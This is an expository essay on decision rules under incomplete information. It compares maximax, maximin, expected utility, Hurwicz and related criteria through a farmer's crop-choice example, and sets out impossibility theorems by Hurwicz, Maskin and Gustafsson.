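# Judging by the best or the worst possible world: optimistic, pessimistic and averaging decision makers under incomplete information

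## What does it mean to judge a theory by its best or worst possible world?

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person or a firm, should rank its options. In most of the cases that interest decision theorists, the agent does not know everything relevant to the choice. For example, an investor does not know next year's prices, and a patient does not know how her body will respond to a new drug. Each has an incomplete theory of the situation, which many different states of affairs would fit.

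An agent in that position can follow one of several competing rules. Maximax values each option by its best possible result, maximin by its worst, and expected utility by the average of its possible results, weighted by probability. According to *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, Sniedovich's tutorial on the worst-case rule, experts still disagree about how to handle even a table of three options and five scenarios when nobody knows which scenario will occur.

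### Worlds, theories and options

A world, often called a state of nature, is a way things might be, complete enough to settle the outcome of every option. An agent's theory is the set of statements the agent takes for granted when deciding. The worlds compatible with the theory are those in which all of these statements are true.

Marković, Vandevelde and colleagues (2023), in *An epistemic logic for modeling decisions in the context of incomplete knowledge*, also describe states of knowledge as sets of worlds. A set with one world represents an agent that knows everything, the set of all worlds represents an agent that knows nothing, and the empty set represents an agent whose assumptions contradict one another. The three rules cannot be applied to an inconsistent theory, because an option has no best or worst result when there are no possible worlds.

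An option is something the agent can do, represented formally as a function from worlds to outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of a cook deciding whether to add another egg to an omelet. Adding the egg makes a large omelet if the egg is fresh and ruins the omelet if it is rotten. Leaving it out makes a small omelet either way. To compare outcomes, the agent assigns each a utility, a number that is higher the more the agent prefers the outcome. The utility of option *a* in world *w* is u(a, w).

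Now take a farmer who has to decide what to do with a field before she knows what the weather will bring. Her theory is that the year will be wet, normal or dry, and that rice, wheat and a lease to a neighbour will pay as follows:

| | Wet | Normal | Dry | Best | Worst | Average, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant rice | 10 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 4.67 |
| Plant wheat | 5 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
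| Lease the land | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The example treats each kind of year as one world, although a real wet year could go in many different ways. This is harmless as long as wet years don't differ from one another in anything the farmer cares about. Her theory may also be wrong. If hail flattens the wheat in July, the actual world is not one of her three, and the numbers in the table don't apply to it.

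### The three valuations

Let W(T) be the set of worlds compatible with theory T. The three ways of valuing an option *a* are then:

- best-case value: best(a, T) = the maximum of u(a, w) over all w in W(T)
- worst-case value: worst(a, T) = the minimum of u(a, w) over all w in W(T)
- expected utility: E(a, T) = the sum of p(w) × u(a, w) over all w in W(T), where p(w) is the probability of world w and the probabilities add up to 1

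(With infinitely many worlds there may be no highest or lowest utility, only a limit that the utilities approach. The limit then takes the place of the maximum or minimum.)

Three agents with the same theory and the same tastes can make different choices about the field. An optimist picks the option with the highest best-case value, so she plants rice, which could yield 10. A pessimist picks the option with the highest worst-case value, so she leases the field, which never yields less than 4, while wheat could yield 3 and rice 0. An averager picks the option with the highest expected utility. If she gives the three years equal weight, she plants wheat, which averages 15/3 = 5, against 14/3 for rice and 4 for the lease.

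Marković and colleagues express the rules in one general formula. The agent first reduces each option's utilities across the compatible worlds to a single number, then chooses the option with the best number. The three agents differ only in how they carry out the first step.

They also object to the whole approach because someone has to fill in a table with a score for every option in every world, and ten yes-or-no facts already produce 1,024 worlds. Worse, in their view, the scores mean little until one knows which rule will process them, so a small change in the problem can force someone to rewrite them all. This objection is fair for engineers who maintain large systems of decision rules, but small tables are enough for studying what the rules mean.

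In the paper's running example, a program must address a customer as Mr, Ms or Mrs. Its utility is 1 if the form of address fits the customer's gender and marital status, and 0 otherwise. With only these two levels of utility, a worst-case value of 1 means that success follows from the theory, a best-case value of 1 means that success is consistent with the theory, and expected utility is the probability of success. If the program knows that the customer is a man but not whether he is married, "Mr" is right in both compatible worlds, so its worst-case value is 1 and the missing information does no harm. If the program knows that the customer is a woman but not whether she is married, "Ms" is right in one world and "Mrs" in the other, so both have a best-case value of 1 and a worst-case value of 0. "Mr" also has a worst-case value of 0, so a strict pessimist has no reason to prefer "Ms" to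 "Mr", even though "Mr" is wrong in every compatible world.

### Ignorance and risk

Unlike the optimist and the pessimist, the averager needs probabilities. Sometimes the problem supplies them, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a lottery with a 50 per cent chance of $100, a 20 per cent chance of $200 and a 30 per cent chance of $300, which pays $180 on average. A choice of this sort is a decision under risk. In a decision under ignorance, the agent knows which worlds are possible but has no probabilities for them. Older books often call these "decisions under uncertainty". Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, calls that label unfortunate, because a gambler at a roulette table is also uncertain but knows the odds.

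Under Gustafsson's version of the Laplace rule, an averager assigns the same probability to every world for which it has no probability, and then maximises expected utility. This rule leads to the choice of wheat in the farmer's table. A well-known weakness is that the answer depends on how finely the agent divides up the worlds.

If the farmer does have views about the weather, she can still be an averager, and the choice then turns on what those views are. Rice has a higher expected utility than wheat exactly when

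10p(wet) + 4p(normal) > 5p(wet) + 7p(normal) + 3p(dry),

which simplifies to p(wet) > 3/8. An averager who thinks a wet year 40 per cent likely plants rice, just as the optimist does. One who gives a dry year 80 per cent and splits the remainder evenly gets 1.4 from rice, 3.6 from wheat and 4 from the lease, so she leases along with the pessimist. A neighbour who sees only what happens to the field therefore cannot tell which kind of agent owns it.

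### Valuing a theory

The formulas for valuing options also apply to theories. Suppose the farmer has already planted rice, so she has no choice left to make. Each world now has a single utility, 10, 4 or 0, and she can ask how good things could be, at best or at worst, if some theory about the weather were true.

Suppose one almanac predicts an extreme year, either wet or dry, and another predicts a normal year. The best world compatible with the first prediction is worth 10, and the worst is worth 0. The second prediction is compatible with only one world, which is worth 4. An optimist would prefer the first almanac to be right, as would an averager who weighs wet and dry equally, since the average of 10 and 0 is 5. A pessimist would prefer the second to be right.

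*Boolean Observation Games* (2022) contains comparisons of this kind. It studies games in which players with incomplete information can reveal the values of variables. The players rank information sets, which are sets of situations they cannot tell apart. A pessimistic player prefers the set with the better worst outcome. A "realist" player, who has no grounds for ruling out any outcome, adds up all the outcomes in each set, which is equivalent to averaging them when the sets are equally large.

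If the agent still has a choice, the natural value of a theory is the value of the best option under it. The farmer's original theory is then worth 10 to the optimist, 4 to the pessimist and 5 to the averager with equal weights. The order of the steps matters for the pessimist. The farmer commits before the rain falls, so she first finds the worst year for each option and then compares the options.

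### Why these are not forecasts

The names "optimist" and "pessimist" can be misleading. In everyday speech an optimist expects things to go well, but an agent that follows maximax need not. It may think a wet year very unlikely, or have no opinion about it, and still rank rice first because 10 is the most that any option could bring.

In the table, the optimist values rice at 10, its yield in a wet year, and wheat at 7, its yield in a normal year. No single year gives both yields, so the ranking is not based on a prediction. Someone who was certain of a wet year would value wheat at 5 and exchange the wheat field for a guaranteed 6, but the optimist would refuse that exchange.

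The option with the highest best-case value, however, contains the highest number in the table, so it is the best option (or tied for best) in the world where that number occurs. The optimist's final choice is therefore always one that a person certain of that world could make. The optimist differs from that person only in how it values the options it does not choose and in what it would accept in exchange for them.

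A pessimist can make a choice that no averager would make, whatever the averager believes. Consider a bet on a coin whose bias is unknown. Calling heads pays 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 otherwise, calling tails pays the reverse, and declining to play pays 4. The pessimist declines, because declining guarantees 4 while either call could pay 0. An averager would never decline, because whatever probability it gives to heads, at least one of the two calls has an expected utility of 5 or more. No belief about the coin can therefore explain the pessimist's choice, which must come from the way it values options.

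An agent can use maximin without believing that the worst case will happen, though writers on the rule do not always make this easy to see. Sniedovich's informal statement of it, "In the face of uncertainty, assume the worst!", sounds like advice about what to believe, and *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* describes the decision maker as playing it safe by treating Nature as an adversary. But Sniedovich's tutorial states explicitly that the model contains no assumption about which scenarios are more likely than others, and that the worst case is the worst case for the option under consideration. In one of its tables, an option with payoffs 8, 9, 7, 1, 2 does worst in the fourth scenario, while an option with payoffs 8, 8, 3, 7, 5 does worst in the third. The image of an adversary describes this calculation accurately if the imaginary opponent picks the world only after the agent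 has moved.

An optimist can also partly account for plausibility without averaging. *A Possibilistic Model for Qualitative Sequential Decision Problems under Uncertainty* (2013) builds on an ordinal counterpart to expected utility that Didier Dubois and Henri Prade proposed in 1995. In their proposal, the agent grades worlds by plausibility without assigning numerical probabilities. *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (2013) gives the optimistic version as a formula. For each world, the agent takes the lower of the world's plausibility and the option's utility there. The option's value is the highest of these results.

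Suppose the farmer grades plausibility on the same scale from 0 to 10 as her payoffs, giving 10 to a normal or a dry year and 3 to a wet one. Rice then scores min(3, 10) = 3 for the wet year, 4 for the normal and 0 for the dry, so its value is 4. Wheat scores 3, 7 and 3, so its value is 7, and the optimistic farmer plants wheat. If all three years have the top grade, the formula reduces to maximax and she goes back to rice. The refinement requires her to compare degrees of plausibility with degrees of utility, and it is far from obvious how anyone would do that.

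### What the numbers have to mean

The optimist and the pessimist need only a ranking of outcomes, because they compare options by their best or worst results. They must know that a lease in a dry year is better than wheat in a dry year, but not by how much. Changing the utilities assigned to outcomes does not change either agent's choices as long as the ranking stays the same.

Averaging is different. Square every number in the farmer's table, which keeps all the outcomes in the same order:

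| | Wet | Normal | Dry | Average, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant rice | 100 | 16 | 0 | 38.7 |
| Plant wheat | 25 | 49 | 9 | 27.7 |
| Lease the land | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The optimist still plants rice and the pessimist still leases, but the averager has moved from wheat to rice. The size of the gaps matters to her. She should plant wheat only if the gain from 5 to 10 in a wet year makes up for the drops from 7 to 4 in a normal year and from 3 to 0 in a dry one.

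Expected utility therefore requires a scale on which differences are meaningful, but the zero point and the unit can be chosen freely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares utility in this respect to temperature. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which doesn't affect how differences compare. Similarly, the farmer could double all her utilities and add 3 without changing what she plants.

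An agent may know how it ranks outcomes without knowing how much better one is than another. It can then still use maximax and maximin, which depend only on the ranking, but not expected utility. This is an advantage, though it does not show that either rule is sensible. An agent that does know the size of the differences may want a rule that takes them into account.

### Where the rules come from

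Equal weighting is the oldest of these ideas. The Laplace rule is based on the principle of indifference, which Gustafsson traces to Pierre-Simon Laplace's 1774 memoir on the probability of causes.

Worst-case calculation is about as old, but at first it did not involve unknown worlds. Sniedovich finds a rudimentary form in the work of Leonhard Euler, and reports that Johann Heinrich Lambert, another eighteenth-century mathematician, stated the aim of making the largest error in a set of survey measurements as small as possible but admitted that he had no general method for doing it. In 1857 James Joseph Sylvester asked for the smallest circle that encloses a given set of points. This also requires minimising a maximum, but every point is known in advance. On Sniedovich's account, a maximin problem belongs to decision theory only when the inner minimum ranges over possibilities and the agent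 does not know which of them is true.

Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, took that step in papers of 1939 and 1945 and then in his book *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950). *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* describes his rule as an adaptation of John von Neumann's theory of games, with Nature as the second player. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a human opponent has a motive to bring about the worst outcome. Natural processes such as the weather have no such motive, so the justification for maximin in these games does not automatically carry over.

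Several alternatives to Wald's rule appeared in 1951. In February, the economist Leonid Hurwicz circulated a three-page note at the Cowles Commission, a centre for mathematical economics, proposing to rank options by a fixed weighted sum of their best-case and worst-case values. Maximax is the limiting case in which the best case gets all the weight. The blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* recounts that he had in mind situations where the evidence is too sparse to support any probabilities, and that he thought these fell outside the expected utility theory of the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage proposed minimax regret the same year, a rule under which the agent judges each option by how far it could fall short of the best one available. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, a RAND Corporation research memorandum, then compared the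 criteria by the axioms they satisfy.

Savage's larger contribution, however, was his 1954 set of axioms for preferences among acts, one of several such systems. He proved that anyone who satisfies them chooses as if maximising expected utility, with a unique probability for every event. If a rational agent must satisfy these axioms, it is never ignorant in the sense that concerned Hurwicz, because its preferences already fix the probabilities. In the preface to the later edition of *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) counted a number of statisticians as "personalistic Bayesians", people who treat probability as a person's degree of belief. Those who defend maximin or the Hurwicz rule have to deny that an agent with nothing to base its probabilities on must satisfy the axioms.

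## Can ignoring everything between the best and the worst case be justified?

The weighted sum that Hurwicz proposed in February 1951 was only one of the rules he was considering. Richard Pettigrew, in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, reads Hurwicz's notes from that year as an attempt to describe every rule that compares options only by their best and worst cases. By the end of the year, Hurwicz had proved that an agent whose preferences meet a few mild-looking conditions must follow a rule of this kind. Kenneth Arrow later helped him tidy up the result, and they published the new version together.

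If the farmer meets Hurwicz's conditions, the 4 that rice pays in a normal year does not affect her decisions. She would rank rice the same as she does now if it paid 10 in a normal year, or nothing.

### The Hurwicz–Arrow theorem

Pettigrew's simplified version puts four conditions on the agent's preferences:

- **Ordering.** The agent ranks every option at least as high as itself, and if it ranks *a* at least as high as *b* and *b* at least as high as *c*, it ranks *a* at least as high as *c*.
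- **Weak dominance.** If *a* does at least as well as *b* in every world, the agent ranks *a* at least as high. If *a* does better in every world, the agent prefers *a*.
- **Permutation.** Only the utilities matter to the agent, and it makes no difference which world carries which.
- **Merging.** If neither of two options has different utilities in two particular worlds, the agent can treat those worlds as one without changing how it ranks the options.

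Merging, or state-splitting invariance, requires that preferences stay the same when one world is divided into two with identical outcomes. Together with permutation, it is meant to express complete ignorance about which world is real. An agent that cares whether its good outcome comes in a wet or a dry year violates permutation, since it treats one of them as more likely. If it changes its mind when someone divides "dry" into "dry with a late frost" and "dry without", it is counting worlds, and the count depends on how it describes them. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, considers merging the condition that best captures complete ignorance.

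Three worlds are enough to show how the proof works. We can write an option as a triple of utilities, where *m* is the lowest, *M* is the highest and *y* is any value in between.

1. The options (m, m, M) and (M, M, m) each have the same utility in the first two worlds. Merging those worlds turns them into (m, M) and (M, m). These differ only by a swap, so the agent is indifferent between them, and it must then be indifferent between the two triples as well.
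2. By permutation, (M, M, m) is worth the same as (m, M, M). It follows that (m, m, M) and (m, M, M) are equally good.
3. By weak dominance, (m, y, M) is at least as good as (m, m, M) and at most as good as (m, M, M). Since those two are equal, (m, y, M) must equal both, whatever *y* is.

It also follows that the agent prefers one option to another if its best and worst cases are both higher. Each option is worth the same as its triple (worst, best, best), and the first option's triple has a higher value in every world.

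Anyone who dislikes the conclusion has reason to examine the first step closely. The natural objection is that (m, m, M) has two bad worlds and one good one, while (M, M, m) has two good worlds and one bad one. The merging condition removes this difference, because each option has one bad world and one good one after the merger.

By Maskin's theorem, a rule meets the conditions exactly when it ranks options only by their best and worst cases, and improving either case never lowers an option's rank. The result doesn't require numerical utilities, so it also applies to an agent that can only rank outcomes by preference.

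### The same result without worlds

Since the proof relies on a rule about dividing up worlds, one might hope to avoid the conclusion by not mentioning worlds at all. Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis (2010), in *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance*, show that this doesn't help. Their agent knows only which consequences each action might have. They impose two conditions:

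- If the menu shrinks but at least one optimal action stays on it, the optimal actions on the shorter menu are exactly the ones that were optimal before and are still there.
- If every consequence of one action is at least as good as every consequence of another, the first action remains at least as good after someone adds the same further consequence to both.

The second condition implies that consequences between the best and the worst make no difference. Rice, for example, has the possible consequences {10, 4, 0}. Everything in {4, 0} is at least as good as 0, so adding 10 to both sides makes {10, 4, 0} at least as good as {10, 0}. Similarly, 10 is at least as good as everything in {10, 4}, so adding 0 to both sides makes {10, 0} at least as good as {10, 4, 0}. The two sets are therefore equally good.

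This gives the theorem less independent support than it seems to. A set lists each consequence once, so the agent has already lost track of how many ways there are to reach it. The second condition is also more demanding than it looks, because it stops the length of the list from mattering, much as merging stops the number of worlds from mattering. A sure 10 is at least as good as anything in {10, 9, 8, 7}. If 0 is added to both, the condition makes {10, 0} at least as good as {10, 9, 8, 7, 0}. Someone who averages the possible consequences gets 5 for the short list and 6.8 for the long one, and would reasonably object that one bad consequence weighs more on a short list. Ben Larbi and colleagues place that averaging rule outside their family, along with a rule that uses the median consequence.

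### Weighing the best case against the worst

Many rules survive these theorems, the Hurwicz rule among them. With weight *x* on the best case and 1 − x on the worst, the farmer's three options score:

- rice: 10x
- wheat: 7x + 3(1 − x) = 3 + 4x
- lease: 4

Wheat scores higher than the lease when 3 + 4x > 4, which means x > 0.25. Rice scores higher than wheat when 10x > 3 + 4x, which means x > 0.5. So the farmer leases below 0.25, plants wheat between 0.25 and 0.5, and plants rice above 0.5. Maximin is the case x = 0, and maximax is the case x = 1.

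Within the larger family, a requirement about scale picks out the Hurwicz rule. In Maskin's restatement of a theorem by Milnor, multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, must not change the agent's choices. Suppose the agent considers an option with best case 1 and worst case 0 exactly as good as a guaranteed *x*. Multiplying these utilities by M − m and adding m then makes an option with best case M and worst case m as good as a guaranteed m + x(M − m), which is the Hurwicz formula. A continuity condition ensures that such an *x* exists. Without the requirement about scale, the weight on the best case could vary with the gap between the two cases, and Pettigrew mentions rules of this sort.

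For any *x* strictly between 0 and 1, the Hurwicz rule, like averaging, depends on the sizes of utilities as well as their order. If we square the farmer's payoffs, rice scores 100*x*, wheat 9 + 40*x* and the lease 16. She leases when *x* is below 0.16 and plants rice when it is above, and no value of *x* leads her to plant wheat.

### Why a coin can help a pessimist

Pessimists and optimists differ in what they gain by choosing at random. In the earlier bet on a coin of unknown bias, a correct call pays 10 and a wrong one pays 0, and a pessimist prefers a sure 4. But if she chooses her call by flipping a fair coin of her own, she has an even chance of being correct whether the unknown coin lands heads or tails. The bet is then worth 5 on average in either case, so its worst-case value is 5 and she prefers to play.

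An optimist gains nothing by tossing her own coin to choose a call. Either call has a best-case value of 10, while the random call has a best-case value of 5. More generally, an even mixture of two options is worth the average of their values in each world, so its best case can't exceed the average of their best cases. An optimist therefore never prefers the mixture to the better option. For an averager, the mixture's expected utility is halfway between those of the two options.

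Randomising between two options helps a pessimist only if they do worst in different worlds. If they share a worst world, the mixture does no better there than the better of the two. In the farmer's table, a dry year is the worst year for both rice and wheat, and the lease pays 4 in any year, so no random choice among these options has a better worst case than leasing.

The pessimist benefits from the coin only if she evaluates the plan before the toss and then sticks to it. Once the coin has landed and the plan is to call heads, her bet could pay 0, so if she can still decline, she will want to take the 4 instead.

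### What singles out the worst case

Milnor used mixtures to separate maximin from the rest of the family. Under his convexity condition, as Maskin presents it, if two options are tied for best, an option that pays halfway between them in every world must also be among the best. Take (0, 0, 8) and (0, 8, 0), which are equally good by permutation. The option halfway between them is (0, 4, 4), so the agent must rank it at least as high as (0, 0, 8). The worst case is still 0, but the best case has dropped from 8 to 4 without making the option less attractive. Repeating the argument lowers the best case to 2, then 1, then ½. By continuity, the agent must rank a guaranteed 0 as high as an option that might pay 8, so the agent's rule is maximin.

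This probably doesn't give anyone a reason to be a pessimist. An optimist rejects the convexity condition because (0, 4, 4) has a lower best case than either of the options it mixes. The condition requires that hedging never hurt, and only someone already inclined to caution would insist on that in every case.

Another objection to this approach, from Maskin, is that it seems odd to base a theory that rejects probabilities on utilities derived from axioms about lotteries. He therefore derives maximin in another way, using only the ranking of outcomes. He replaces convexity with what he calls weak pessimism, which requires only that the agent, at least once, choose an option with a lower best case over one with a higher best case.

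One such choice is enough to fix all the others. Suppose a farmer who cares only about the order of outcomes takes wheat, which ranges from 3 to 7, over rice, which ranges from 0 to 10. Since only order matters to her, she must take the narrower range whenever it lies strictly inside the wider one, as wheat's does here. She must therefore also take wheat over a crop that ranges from 2.99 to a million. By the same reasoning, choosing the wider range once would commit her to maximax. A farmer who wants to be cautious about some things and bold about others therefore needs utilities whose sizes matter as well as their order.

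In *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria*, Brafman and Tennenholtz ask which patterns of choice an observer could explain as maximin by assigning suitable values to each action in each world. The observer knows how the agent ranks its actions for every set of worlds it might consider possible. They require these rankings to satisfy a condition on how preferences carry over when two such sets combine, and another condition they call closure under chains.

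Their example is about exercise. Someone prefers skiing to walking when it snows and walking to skiing when it rains. She walks if it might do either, so apparently she dislikes skiing in the rain more than walking in the snow. She also prefers skiing to jogging in warm weather and jogging to skiing in the rain. She skis if it might be warm or raining, so she dislikes jogging in warm weather more than skiing in the rain. Closure under chains then requires that she dislike jogging in warm weather more than walking in the snow. If she prefers walking to jogging when it is warm and jogging to walking when it snows, she must therefore walk when it might be warm or snowing.

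The requirement resembles ordinary transitivity, but it orders dislikes. Brafman and Tennenholtz remark that they would have obtained maximax if they had compared the better action in each world instead of the worse one. With two actions, an observer who is free to assign the values can't distinguish maximin from maximax. The observer can replace each action's value in each world with minus the other action's value there. An action then has the higher maximum exactly when it used to have the higher minimum, so an optimist with the new values makes the same choices as a pessimist with the old ones, whichever worlds they consider possible. The difference in value between the two actions in each world stays the same.

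### What looking only at extremes costs

The theorems use a weak form of dominance. Strong dominance also requires the agent to prefer an option that is at least as good as another in every world and better in at least one. Both extreme rules violate this. Suppose the neighbour offers to pay 7 instead of 4 in wet years and leaves the rest of the lease unchanged. A pessimist is indifferent to this change, because the worst case is still 4. An optimist would also be indifferent to free irrigation that raised rice from 0 to 4 in a dry year.

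Both offers matter to a Hurwicz farmer with a weight strictly between 0 and 1, and to a pessimistic farmer who uses the best case to break ties. Ben Larbi and colleagues show that these rules satisfy a strict version of their second condition, which maximin and maximax fail. But neither farmer would care if a normal year paid 9 for rice instead of 4. Pettigrew notes that Hurwicz's conditions are close to contradictory for this reason. They make (m, m, M) and (m, M, M) equally good, while strong dominance requires the agent to prefer the second.

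Schwarz, in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, gives a more extreme example. Two people find a discarded plastic bag in a park, and one offers the other a deal. If the bag contains a red tetrahedron with certain initials in green ink, the other person pays a penny, and otherwise receives a million pounds. A pessimist refuses. Giving the best case some weight would make the deal acceptable, but it wouldn't solve the underlying problem. The reverse deal pays the million only if the tetrahedron is there and costs a penny otherwise. Both deals have the same best and worst cases, so every rule in Hurwicz's family ranks them equally.

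The obvious reply is that nobody is ignorant about plastic bags in this sense. Schwarz would agree, since he doubts that any agent is ever unable to assign even vague probabilities. He thinks studying ignorance is useful because it shows how badly an agent would choose without probabilities.

The Laplace rule respects strong dominance, because raising the payoff in any world raises the average. But its ranking can change when worlds with the same outcomes are merged or split. In Gustafsson's example, one option pays 8 in one world and 2 in another, while a second option pays 1 and 7. With equal probabilities, the first averages 5 and the second 4. If we split the second world into two worlds with the same outcomes, the first option averages (8 + 2 + 2)/3 = 4 and the second (1 + 7 + 7)/3 = 5, so the ranking reverses. The farmer could reverse her own choice in the same way by distinguishing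 wet years with a rainy spring from wet years with a rainy autumn. Rice would then average 6 and wheat 5, and she would switch from wheat to rice without having learned anything about the weather.

The game theorist Ken Binmore considers this fatal to the Laplace rule. He asks why an agent who knows nothing about the worlds should treat duplicates of one world as separate and equally probable.

### Gustafsson's impossibility theorem

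Gustafsson replies that the objection would also rule out every plausible alternative. He proves that no rule can satisfy all five of these conditions: transitivity, strong dominance, state-splitting invariance, indifference between two options that differ only by a swap of two worlds, and expansion consistency. Expansion consistency means that adding an option never changes how the agent ranks the existing ones.

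The proof begins with two worlds and two options, (2, 1) and (1, 2). These differ by a swap, so the agent is indifferent. Splitting the second world turns them into the first two rows of this table, and a third option then joins them:

| | World 1 | World 2a | World 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Option B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Option C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

State-splitting invariance implies that the agent is still indifferent between A and B after the split, and expansion consistency implies that adding C doesn't change this. B and C differ only by a swap of worlds 1 and 2b, so the agent is indifferent between them too. Transitivity then requires the agent to be indifferent between A and C. But C is as good as A in worlds 1 and 2b and better in world 2a, so strong dominance requires the agent to prefer C.

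This is nearly the same argument as the proof of the Hurwicz–Arrow theorem, with m = 1 and M = 2. Hurwicz thought the equality of A and C revealed something about ignorance, whereas Gustafsson takes it as a sign that one of the premises is wrong. He rejects state-splitting invariance because he finds the other four conditions compelling, and concludes that every plausible rule depends on how the agent divides the possibilities into worlds.

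The argument depends heavily on what counts as "plausible". Maximin and the Hurwicz rule respect state-splitting, but Gustafsson excludes them because they violate strong dominance. A defender could point out that a pessimist never prefers a dominated option and at worst fails to rule it out. The pessimist could also remove dominated options before applying maximin. In the table, though, she would then be indifferent between A and B and between B and C but prefer C to A, which violates transitivity.

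Schwarz notes that philosophers have disputed several of the conditions. Lara Buchak's work on risk-averse agents challenges strong dominance, and Amartya Sen's work on polite agents challenges expansion consistency. But Schwarz thinks the puzzle survives, because we can imagine an agent that cares only about its immediate pleasure. Such an agent has no reason to break a condition out of risk aversion or politeness, yet it still can't satisfy all five.

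If the ranking depends on how the agent divides up worlds, and that division is arbitrary, the ranking is arbitrary too. Gustafsson therefore suggests a principled division, which treats two worlds as distinct exactly when some possible option would have different outcomes in them. Outcomes count as the same only if rationality requires indifference between them. He admits that this would probably increase the number of worlds enormously, and he doesn't claim to have solved the problem. Giving equal probabilities to an option's distinct outcomes instead of to worlds doesn't help either, because options A and C each have the outcomes 1 and 2 and would again be ranked equally.

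Schwarz suspects that Gustafsson's fine division gives terrible advice. Suppose someone has seen a thousand ravens, all black, and can bet that the next one will be black or that it won't. There are more ways for a raven to be some other colour than to be black, so if each way counts as a separate world with equal probability, she should bet against black. Schwarz prefers a proposal by the philosopher Roger White, which gives two possibilities equal probability only when the evidence is neutral between them. But an agent that follows this proposal first forms degrees of belief and then acts on them, so Schwarz doesn't count it as a rule for deciding under ignorance.

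### Can a better rule avoid the cost?

Several more refined rules keep something of the worst-case idea. By Gustafsson's theorem each of them must give something up, and he identifies what:

| Rule | What it violates |
|---|---|
| Laplace | State-splitting invariance |
| Maximin, Hurwicz | Strong dominance |
| Leximin | State-splitting invariance |
| Protective criterion | Transitivity |
| Minimax regret | Expansion consistency and strong dominance |

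Leximin compares the worst cases first, then the second-worst if those are tied, and so on. It ranks C above A in the table, because C's payoffs in ascending order are 1, 2, 2 and A's are 1, 1, 2. But it also ranks B above A, although the two were tied before the split. A leximin agent counts worlds to break ties, so it is open to Binmore's complaint about the Laplace rule. Maskin considers an agent that cares only about the ranking of outcomes, respects strong dominance, ignores the labels of worlds and disregards worlds in which all the options do equally well. He shows that, if there are enough different levels of outcome, this agent must use either leximin or the mirror-image rule that starts from the best case. Weak pessimism again rules out the optimistic version.

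The protective criterion, which Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson studied in 1988, sets aside the worlds in which two options do equally well and compares their worst cases in the rest. A and C differ only in world 2a, where C yields 2 and A yields 1, so the agent prefers C. A and B differ everywhere and have the same worst case, so they tie. B and C differ in worlds 1 and 2b, and also tie. An agent holding C would therefore be willing to exchange it for B, and then B for A, ending up with an option it considers worse than C.

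Under Savage's minimax regret, the agent measures how far each option falls short of the best payoff available in each world, and chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. For the farmer, the best payoffs in the three worlds are 10, 7 and 4. Rice falls short by 0, 3 and 4; wheat by 5, 0 and 1; and the lease by 6, 3 and 0. The largest shortfall is 4 for rice, 5 for wheat and 6 for the lease, so she plants rice, like the optimist, even though the rule also guards against a worst case.

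Suppose she could also plant sorghum, which pays 8 in a dry year and nothing otherwise. Rice's largest shortfall is now 8, in a dry year, while wheat's is still 5, the lease's is still 6 and sorghum's is 10. Adding sorghum therefore makes her switch from rice to wheat, even though she does not intend to plant sorghum. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommends the rule for elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards. This sensitivity to the available options may be acceptable for someone whose critics will compare her choice with what she could have done.

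If the menu never changes, an observer can't tell minimax regret from plain pessimism (maximin) either. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that minimax regret can represent any pattern of choice that maximin can, using different values, and vice versa.

Congar and Maniquet (2010), in *A trichotomy of attitudes for decision-making under complete ignorance*, leave little hope of finding another rule, closer to averaging, with less serious drawbacks. They keep a strong form of dominance, invariance under duplication of worlds, Savage's independence condition and invariance under changes of scale, but require transitivity only for strict preference. Only three rules meet all these requirements: the protective criterion, a "hazardous" criterion that is its optimistic mirror image, and a neutral criterion. Under the neutral criterion, as they define it, an agent prefers one option to another only when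 the other two criteria both rank the first option higher.

The protective criterion ranks the farmer's options with the lease first, then wheat, then rice, and the hazardous criterion reverses the order. The neutral criterion therefore gives her no preference among the three. None of these rankings depends on the averager's reason for planting wheat, which is that it does reasonably well across all the years.

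## What happens when an assumption is added?

So far, the farmer's theory has been that the year will be wet, normal or dry. Suppose she adds a statement to it, perhaps because a forecaster she trusts rules out a dry year. In classical logic, everything that followed from the old theory still follows, so the addition removes the compatible worlds in which the new statement is false and adds none. (Information that makes an agent withdraw an assumption or think of a new possibility is not a plain addition.) The new statement must be consistent with the old theory, or no worlds will be left.

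### Why optimists can only be disappointed

Write T + A for theory T with statement A added. Every world in W(T + A) is also in W(T). Take any option *a* and the world in W(T + A) where it does best. That world was already compatible with T, so the option's best-case value under T was at least as high. The same reasoning applies to the world where *a* does worst. Therefore:

- best(a, T + A) ≤ best(a, T)
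- worst(a, T + A) ≥ worst(a, T)

The result for each option extends to the agent's whole situation. An optimist values a theory by the highest best-case value among its options, which can't rise if none of the best-case values rises. A pessimist values it by the highest worst-case value, which can't fall if none of the worst-case values falls.

The optimistic farmer values rice at 10. She lowers this to 4 if she learns that the year won't be wet, and to 0 if she then learns that it won't be normal. The pessimistic farmer values wheat at 3. She raises this to 5 if she learns that the year won't be dry, and to 7 if she then learns that it won't be wet. Both end with the crop's actual yield, which the optimist had at first overestimated and the pessimist underestimated.

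An added assumption can disappoint the optimist without making her worse off. "Not wet" lowers her valuation of her prospects from 10 to 7, but it also leads her to plant wheat, which yields 3 more than rice in both normal and dry years.

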